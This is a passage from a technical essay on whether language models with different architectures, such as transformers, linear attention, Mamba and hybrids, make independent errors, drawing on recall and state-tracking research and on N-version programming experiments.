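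The conversions described so far keep an entry, or a share of one, for every earlier token. Turning a transformer into a recurrent model is a bigger change, because the new layers have to fit the whole text into a memory of fixed size. It works better than one might expect because the old weights remain useful. The query, key and value matrices have close counterparts in linear attention and in state-space layers such as Mamba, so a researcher can copy them across and train the new model to imitate the original transformer.

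In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) replaced half of the attention layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Mamba layers. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.0 to 7.35 out of 10. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 29.6%. The researchers had also trained the hybrid on preference data, which may explain the rise.

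*LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024) went further and converted every layer of Llama 3 8B to linear attention combined with a short sliding window, using only 40 million tokens of training. The average over five tests of common sense and simple science rose slightly, from 73.1 to 74.2, but the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test given with five worked examples in the prompt, fell from 66.6 to 52.8. More training might have closed the gap, but in this case the conversion changed which tasks the model could do. Conversion can even change the order in which a model generates text, as with DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model made from an autoregressive one.

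All conversions are limited as evidence because the new model starts with its parent's weights, and so with nearly everything the parent learned, including its mistakes. DeepSeek V3, the ancestor of both models in the table, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the conversion to sparse attention added about 6% to that. If V3.1 had learned a false date from its training text, V3.2-Exp would very probably repeat it. Conversion proves that the new architecture can perform about as well as the old one with some set of weights, but not that training from scratch would find those weights or others that make the same mistakes.

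Results can differ when both models are trained from scratch. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* compares a hybrid with a full-attention model trained using the same recipe, and the hybrid scored higher on both short and long texts. If linear attention only approximated full attention with less memory and computation, the hybrid should at best have tied.

### Whether separately trained models converge

For models with no common parent, the sceptical view depends on the claim that similar data lead different networks to similar solutions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this claim. The hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations (the vectors they compute for inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows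 of real things. Text and images would both be shadows of the same reality.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer solutions work for a model that has to perform many tasks than for one that performs a few. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best solution, whatever its architecture. Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

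Comparing representations takes some care, because the coordinates of two models have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. For each input, they found the k inputs whose vectors lie closest in model A, did the same for model B, and measured how far the two lists overlap:

alignment = average over inputs of |N_A ∩ N_B| / k

An input contributes 0.5 to the score if five of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak ones did. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models when the language models received captions and the vision models received the matching pictures. The highest of these scores was about 0.16, far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours among a thousand inputs, but far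 below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea more directly by training a translator between the vectors of different text-embedding models without showing it any matching pairs. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. This is strong evidence that separately trained models share structure, but the models were all transformers, so it is weaker evidence that models with different architectures do.

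*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two architectures, using a small transformer, Pythia-160M, and a Mamba model of similar size. Both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The researchers split each model's internal vectors into features, such as one that responds to a particular kind of word, and found that most features in one model had a close match in the other. Both models had also learned a similar mechanism for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, although Mamba wrote a token's information into its memory one position late. This is about the most relevant result for the sceptical view, but the models were tiny by current standards and, unlike competing commercial models, had the same training data.

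Critics have focused on how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity measures rise with the width and depth of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which two sets of vectors can line up by chance, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, from which researchers often report the best match. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that any remaining similarity must be accidental, and using the result as a baseline. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall shape of the two spaces, but the agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained.

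Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that they could substantially change the value of CKA, one of the most widely used similarity measures, without changing what the network does. A high or low CKA score is therefore weak evidence about whether two models will give the same answers.

Even a perfect measure of convergence would not show that models share mistakes. The hypothesis predicts that good models converge on an accurate picture of the world, and a wrong answer is a place where a model's picture is still inaccurate. Two models could agree on nearly everything they get right and still make unrelated mistakes. For them to share mistakes, something has to push both toward the same wrong answer, such as a false claim common in both training sets or a tempting wrong option. Similar training data could well do that even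 if the models use different attention mechanisms, but we would have to compare their wrong answers to find out.

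## The view that architecture changes what a model can do

Similar training data can lead two models to make the same factual errors, but it cannot restore a detail that a model's memory has already lost. A transformer with full attention keeps an entry for every earlier token and can look back at any of them. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory, so in a long enough text it must drop information before reaching the question that needs it. But because it updates its memory at every token, it can carry out as many sequential steps as the text has tokens, while the number a transformer can carry out depends on its number of layers, however long the text is.

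If both limits matter in practice, the two designs should fail on different inputs. A recurrent model should do worse at finding one number in a list of 500 phone numbers, and a transformer should do worse at working out where a ball ends up after 500 swaps of five cups. A buyer who used one to check the other would then catch errors that two transformers might share. The argument applies mainly to linear attention and state-space layers, because grouped-query attention, MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention all keep at least a shared or compressed entry for each earlier token.

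### How a fixed-size memory works

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax. If we also leave out the scaling, the output at position t is the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query:

o_t = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t), over all i ≤ t

Since v_i (k_i · q_t) equals (v_i k_iᵀ) q_t, the query can move outside the sum:

o_t = S_t q_t, where S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

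Softmax prevents the model from combining keys and values before applying the query, because the exponential of a dot product does not separate into one factor for the key and one for the query. Without softmax, the model can discard the individual keys and values and keep only a matrix S, the running sum of their products. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries per head, regardless of the text's length.

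To look something up, the model multiplies S by a query. If all keys are unit vectors at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored under it. Otherwise, the result for key k_j is

S k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i, over all i ≠ j

and the sum is interference from the other entries. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles, so a head with keys of that length cannot store more than 128 distinct keys without interference. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, give this as the reason why linear attention has trouble with exact retrieval from long texts.

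Updates cause a second problem. Suppose a stock report lists 3 chairs and later corrects the number to 5, and the model stores both numbers under the same unit key k. The running sum is then 3kᵀ + 5kᵀ = 8kᵀ, and a lookup returns 8, a number that appears nowhere in the report. (Full attention would keep both entries. With identical keys it would weight them equally and return 4, unless position information favoured the later one.)

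The delta rule fixes this by first reading what the memory holds under the new key, and then writing only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The model computes β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If β_t is 1 and the memory returns 3 for the key k when the correction to 5 arrives, the update adds the difference of 2, and a later lookup returns 5. Entries under keys at right angles to k do not change.

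Mamba-2, a recurrent layer from 2024, has a gate instead. It multiplies the whole memory by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before it adds the new product. This clears out old material quickly, but it weakens all entries equally. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang and colleagues propose, combines the two:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

If α_t is near 0, the model erases its memory, for instance when the topic changes, and if α_t is 1, the formula reduces to the plain delta rule.

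| Update rule | Lookup after storing 3, then 5 | Entries under unrelated keys |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 8 | unchanged |
| Gate only, α = 0.5 at the second step | 6.5 | halved |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 5 | unchanged |
| Gated delta rule, β = 1, α = 0.5 at the second step | 5 | halved |

Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single number α_t with a vector that has one entry for each component of the key:

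S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Different parts of one head's memory can then fade at different rates, so the head could hold a name for thousands of tokens while the rest of its contents is replaced every few sentences.

The original Mamba, from 2023, comes from a different tradition, that of state-space models. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the general form as

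h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t + D_t x_t

where h is the memory, x the input and y the output. In S4, an earlier model of this kind, the matrices are the same for every token. Mamba computes a step size δ_t from each token and sets A_t = exp(δ_t A), where A is a fixed diagonal matrix. B_t and C_t also depend on the token. If an entry of A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the corresponding part of the memory, and a step size of 3 keeps only 5%. Mamba can therefore hold its memory steady through filler words and overwrite it when something important appears.

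### Copying and looking things up

The simplest test of a fixed memory is to copy a text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit that holds for every recurrent model, whatever its update rule. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state of its memory. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. If the string has L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D, there are Dᴸ equally likely strings, and

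probability of an error ≥ 1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A two-layer transformer can do much better. It finds the earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed them. This works for any string in which no sequence of n tokens occurs twice, and the network has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. The transformer's cache still grows in proportion to the length, so it lacks the recurrent model's memory savings.

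*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves a similar lower bound for associative recall, the task of completing a pair that occurred earlier in the text. For example, after a passage mentions Tim Rice, a model should be able to predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again.

Both limits matter less in practice than they appear to. The copying theorem assumes random strings, while ordinary text is easier to compress. The bound also allows long strings. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and real models have far larger memories.

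Recurrent models fail well before they reach the bound. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text, but on lists of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). In a copying test, the researchers shuffled the words to make the text harder to compress. Both families got worse, and even the largest Mamba could not copy a single 300-token string correctly.

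The order of the prompt also matters. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on a lookup task with the search key placed before the text instead of after it. The recurrent models succeeded even on texts much longer than those in training, because they only had to store the key and check the text for a match. The failures on phone numbers are therefore specific to prompts that put the question after the text, as many people do when they ask a chatbot about a document.

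Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much linear attention can hold in practice. They trained small models to memorise random pairs and varied the size of the memory, the number of parameters and the number of heads. Only the size of the memory mattered much:

pairs recalled ≈ S / 32

where S is the number of entries in the memory and the vocabulary has 8,192 tokens. A memory of 1,024 numbers thus holds about 32 pairs, although at 32 bits per number it would have room for over 1,000.

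With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the number of pairs falls slightly, to S / 36. A memory the size of one layer's in their language models should therefore hold about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training single layers on texts of 16,000 tokens with 4,096 pairs each. A layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 pairs and one with the plain running sum recalled 3,018, both far more than a list of 70 phone numbers requires.

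Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute the language models' poor performance to ordinary training, which they say does not teach linear attention to use its capacity. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare pair from earlier in the same passage, so training seldom rewards recall. A softmax model learned to copy from such text anyway, but a comparable linear model did not do so reliably. For only the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context. The linear model's disadvantage on distant pairs then disappeared, though its general predictions became slightly worse.

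This weakens the case for relying on architectural differences. A developer can remove much of the recurrent model's characteristic failure by changing the training text, and a buyer who looked only at the architecture would not notice the change.

An older result overstates the gap for today's models. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that associative recall accounted for 82% of the difference in prediction quality between transformers and gated convolutions, although only 6.4% of the tokens involved it. A convolution applies the same learned filter to every text, so it cannot easily retrieve information from 9 tokens back in one sentence and 400 in the next. The layers in current hybrids compute their updates from the text itself, so they do not have this limitation.

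### Tracking a changing state

The other half of the argument concerns tasks like tracking the ball under the cups. To find the ball after a series of swaps, one has to apply them in order, because swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A model faces similar problems when it tracks the values of variables in a program or the positions of pieces in a chess game.

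Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal analyse this task with circuit complexity, the theory of how many layers of simple logical operations a problem requires. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can handle. Tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If NC¹ is strictly larger, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for series of every length. The proof also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and that the model answers at once, without writing out intermediate steps.

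Mamba has the same limit. Its matrices A_t are diagonal, so each component of the memory fades separately and none can move into another's place. How much of an old entry survives therefore doesn't depend on the order of the updates, and a circuit of fixed depth can combine all the updates at once. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a traditional recurrent network with a single layer learned the task for long series. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the series grew, although Mamba never needed more than the transformer and often needed fewer. Pairing a transformer with a Mamba model would therefore add little protection against shared errors on the hardest tasks of this kind.

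The delta rule makes a real difference possible, because its matrix I − βkkᵀ is not diagonal. Take a memory with two components and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. Then

I − kkᵀ = [½ ½; ½ ½] and I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With β at 1, the update replaces both components with their average, and the information about which was which is gone. With β at 2, it swaps them, which is exactly the operation that the cups require. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) is the main source for this change, which amounts to letting β range from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.

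Few commercial developers have adopted the wider range, although it only requires doubling a number and adds almost no computation. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that uses it, and reports that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 keep the narrower range. The recurrent layers in those three models therefore lack the form of the delta rule that, in theory, has an advantage in tracking states.

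Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, narrows the difference by making transformers more capable. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so its number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take in a row. A transformer can write down the position of the ball after every swap, and each new line then needs only one lookup and one small change. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer whose reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the input can solve every problem that needs only a finite number of states, including the five cups.

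Reasoning helps recurrent models less with their own weakness, retrieval from the context, because it cannot recover a phone number that the model's memory no longer holds. Kaiyue Wen, Xingyu Dang and Kaifeng Lyu proved in 2024 that chain of thought does not close the gap between recurrent models and transformers on this task, but that adding a single attention layer does. Among models that reason at length, the architectures should therefore differ mostly in retrieval. The transformer's weakness remains when it answers immediately or makes a mistake in one of its written steps.

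### Hybrids

Wen and colleagues' result suggests combining attention with recurrent layers, which developers had already begun to do. AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Every second one of its 32 layers has a mixture of experts in place of an ordinary feed-forward network. Since only the four attention layers have a cache that grows with the text, Jamba needs 4 gigabytes of cache for 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size.

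AI21 chose the ratio after training models with 1.3 billion parameters. Hybrids with three and with seven Mamba layers per attention layer performed almost identically, so it chose seven, which takes less compute. A pure Mamba model did about as well on many benchmarks but much worse on a few. It labeled film reviews as positive or negative with 48.8% accuracy, no better than chance, while the transformer reached 84.1% and the hybrid 90.9%. The pure model often wrote a comment or a rating instead of one of the two labels in the prompt's examples. It seems to have had trouble copying the format, and a few attention layers were enough to correct that.

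Most later hybrids keep a larger share of attention, though MiniMax-Text-01 has the same ratio as Jamba:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (March 2024) | Mamba | 7 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025) | Lightning Attention | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next (September 2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | Mamba-2 | about 4 |
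| Olmo Hybrid (2026) | Gated DeltaNet with the wider range | 3 |

Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. Its attention layers have an extra gate that scales their output, and they apply the rotation that encodes position to only part of each query and key. Raschka explains that the model keeps these layers because Gated DeltaNet is less exact at finding content. Kimi Linear uses MLA for its attention layers, so even the part of the cache that grows is small.

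Most models pair each attention or recurrent part with a feed-forward part, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 treats each part as its own layer. The Nano version has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and 6 attention layers. The much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra has a similar ratio, with four Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer.

To find out how so few attention layers can be enough, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of trained hybrids in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Their models had about 0.2 billion parameters and alternated full attention with either a sliding window or a recurrent layer. Preventing the full-attention layers from reaching back more than about 2,048 tokens made predictions that depended on distant text much worse. Restricting the other layers in the same way changed little, even when they were Gated DeltaNet layers,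 which have no built-in limit on how far back their information can come from.

A second test supported the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues hid a piece of information in a long text and checked after each layer whether a simple classifier could recover it from the model's vectors. The classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers. With enough training, all the hybrids they compared reached similar long-text performance, but those with large sliding windows took the longest. This is probably because a window of 2,048 tokens contains most of what the model needs to predict the next word, so training does little to push the full-attention layers to search further back.

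If large hybrids work the same way, they look up distant facts with the same mechanism as ordinary transformers, and the buyer with the phone list gains little by pairing the two. But the models in this test were small, and half their layers used full attention, compared with a quarter or a fifth in recent commercial hybrids. In a model with fewer attention layers, the recurrent layers may have to do more of the lookup.

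The best argument that hybrids still differ from transformers comes from Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues prove that a model with both recurrent and attention layers can solve problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. For example, a program might rearrange a list of positions many times and then read the entry at one of them. The recurrent layers could track the positions, and the attention layers could fetch the entry. Small hybrids learned such tasks in the team's experiments, so training can produce this ability in practice. Olmo Hybrid itself also outscored a closely matched transformer on long-text retrieval, a task on which pure recurrent models do badly.

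### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has used linear, full and sparse attention in turn. Its MiniMax-Text-01 was one of the first large hybrids. In October 2025 the company released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining (the stage in which the model learns to predict text), wrote the company's account of the decision, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published on Hugging Face on 30 October (MiniMax, 2025). The account gives three reasons for using full attention.

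The main reason was quality. On the benchmarks MiniMax used at the time, such as MMLU and the long-text test LongBench, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer. The team then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not trust that the result would hold for even larger models, or that the hybrid had no other weaknesses that nobody had tested.

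The second reason was the difficulty of testing. A reliable comparison on hard tasks takes a great deal of computation, and one month's result may reverse with the next month's data. The third was immature software. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and MiniMax had no good way to reuse linear attention's memory between conversations that begin with the same text. Sun also regards saving computation as the only practical reason to replace full attention. The account therefore matches the efficiency view on motive, but it also includes evidence that replacing full attention changed what the model could do.

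MiniMax published no scores for the linear hybrid's deficits, but it did so for another design that it rejected. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes attempts to convert some of M2's layers to sliding windows and continue training, for up to trillions of tokens:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
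| RULER, several lookups, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation into English from a language taught in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The two models look interchangeable in the first three rows. The remaining rows show a difference in what they can do on tasks that need many details from a long prompt, which is where one would expect it. After further training on instructions, the results were less one-sided. The version with sliding windows scored lower on a simulated telecom help desk (21.0 against 32.5) but higher on a simulated shop (67.5 against 62.3).

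These results may be due more to conversion than to sliding windows. Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that search the text develop early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly move their work to other layers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, reports that its models with sliding windows matched or exceeded full attention once each head had a learned way to put its weight on no token. Sun says that this feature was not the cause of MiniMax's problem. The two companies trained on different data with different recipes, so comparing their reports cannot settle which is right about the design.

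MiniMax did not stay with full attention, but it did not return to a fixed-size memory either. For M3, it developed the method that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, and a small indexer gives each block the score of its best-matching token:

M_b = max (q · k_j) / √d, over all tokens j in block b

Each group of query heads then attends to only 16 blocks (at most 2,048 tokens), always including the most recent one. The other tokens remain in the cache, as in DeepSeek's sparse attention, so the model can still go back to any part of the text. In a test with a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, MiniMax's method performed on par with full grouped-query attention and needed 28 times less computation for attention at a length of one million tokens.

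Other developers read the evidence differently. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Alibaba first offered Qwen3-Next as an alternative to its full-attention models, then used the same hybrid design for its main series with Qwen3.5. Ant Group's trillion-parameter Ling 2.5 used Lightning Attention, the linear attention that MiniMax had abandoned. At a length of 32,000 tokens, it generated text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, a transformer of the same size, though it was not among the strongest models of its time.

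Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of layer used. In Lightning Attention, each head's memory fades at a fixed rate, whatever the text contains. New entries are added without the delta rule's correction, so the layer would return a number between 5 and 8 for the chairs in stock. MiniMax's experience is therefore weak evidence about Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, both of which can overwrite an old entry. Ant Group has since switched to Kimi Delta Attention.

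The evidence that architecture causes failures on particular tasks is thus strongest for purely recurrent models, and developers design hybrids to eliminate those failures. Kimi K3 keeps full attention in about a quarter of its attention and recurrent layers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra in about a fifth. That is enough to remove much of the difference from a transformer's errors that a buyer would have counted on. Any remaining difference is most likely to appear when the model has to use many exact details from a long prompt, or track a changing state without writing anything down.

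## The view that different designs do not guarantee independent failures

A buyer who pairs a transformer with a recurrent model assumes that two systems built in different ways will fail on different inputs. N-version programming, a software engineering method that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1977, relies on the same assumption. N separate teams write the same program from one specification. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the majority result, which masks a fault in any single version.

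Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent teams would seldom build the same fault into two or more versions of a program. Many reliability calculations made the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, two or more of them fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers therefore expected to need less testing, and someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

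### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed if it crashed or if any of its results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

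Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. They also gave everyone the same function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that several versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs.

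Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. To find out how many joint failures independence would predict, Knight and Leveson used the observed failure rates p₁ to p₂₇:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) = P₀

P(exactly one fails) = Σ P₀ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) = P₁

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

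If the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In the experiment, they did so on 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. With the same failure rates, independence also implies fewer than one input on which three or more versions fail, but there were 704, including two on which eight failed.

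Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher or computer room does not explain these faults. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if they failed independently.

### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They argued that the programmers were students doing a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a program with a six-page specification left little room for different solutions. In their view, Knight and Leveson had tested a casual way of writing several programs, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six flight-control programs, in which only two of the 82 faults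 removed before acceptance were identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the programmers had done their own testing. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any earlier UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Experience did not seem to protect programmers from shared failures. The faults of one participant with more than ten years of professional work caused failures that coincided with those of a student who had none. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to find different solutions.

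In their most important reply, they point out that the UCLA study counted identical faults, and that its published results include no test of whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led group later ran that test on 20 programs developed with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

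A better objection, from Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), is that the anti-missile program contains many OR operations, which give "yes" if any of several conditions holds. If a version wrongly computes "no" for one condition, the mistake stays hidden whenever another condition is correctly "yes". It shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as frequent, so the anti-missile program may be close to a worst case. But the programs in the NASA experiment had few places where mistakes could be hidden this way, and their failures still coincided. On average, voting among three of them reduced the failure rate only to about a quarter of a single program's.

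The experiment therefore gives good reason not to assume independence by default, but not to expect ten times as many joint failures elsewhere as independence would predict. Separate versions can still be useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 27 versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

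Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, reanalysed the 162 pairs with one version from each university. On average, both members of a pair failed on about 11 inputs in a million. That is 30 times the rate under independence, but one sixty-fourth of the average failure rate of a single version. The average also hides large differences between pairs:

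| Pairs with one version from each university | Number |
|---|---|
| At least one version never failed | 72 |
| Both versions failed, but never on the same input | 54 |
| Both versions failed on some of the same inputs | 36 |

All the joint failures came from 36 of the 162 pairs, or 22%. A million tests are too few to show whether the other 126 would ever fail together. Still, someone choosing two of these programs would have learned more from testing that pair than from knowing that different people had written them.

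### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved more than one version. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

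But versions with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, yet more than one version failed on the same input only eight times.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, so programmers can make unrelated mistakes on them. For the same reason, finding that two language models compute their answers by different mechanisms would not establish that they fail on different questions.

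### Why isolated teams still fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), published the year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why isolation is not enough to make failures independent. For every input x, they define θ(x) as the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on x. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the input.

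Suppose two teams work in perfect isolation, so each draws its program at random from all those that teams might write. On a given input x, the two programs then fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, the inputs vary, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

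P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult.

For example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on hard inputs half the time and never on the others. Each program's average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so independence would give two programs a joint failure rate of 0.05² = 0.25%. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as high. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in failure probability across inputs.

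This is because one program's failure is evidence about the input. Before either program runs, the second has a 5% chance of failing. If the first fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the second program's chance of failing rises to 50%. This can happen even if the teams didn't copy from each other or make the same mistake.

This formula also applies to the two 80% accurate models that shared 62 errors in 1,000 instead of 40 because half the questions were hard and half easy. Their joint failure rate is 0.2² + 0.0225 = 0.0625.

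Variation in difficulty also limits how much a vote can help. In the example with 10% hard inputs, a majority of three programs fails on half the hard inputs, the same rate as a single program. If failures were independent across all inputs, the vote would cut the overall failure rate from 5% to about 0.7%. If programs failed on the hard inputs 60% of the time, a vote of three would fail on 65% of them, and adding more programs would raise that rate further.

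Eckhardt and Lee also work through a milder case, in which programs fail on one input in 5,000 on average and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five.

### Designs that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. A project manager can try to change this by making the teams use different programming languages, algorithms or test methods, a practice called forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for programs written with method A and θ_B for those written with method B. On a given input, both programs fail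 with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

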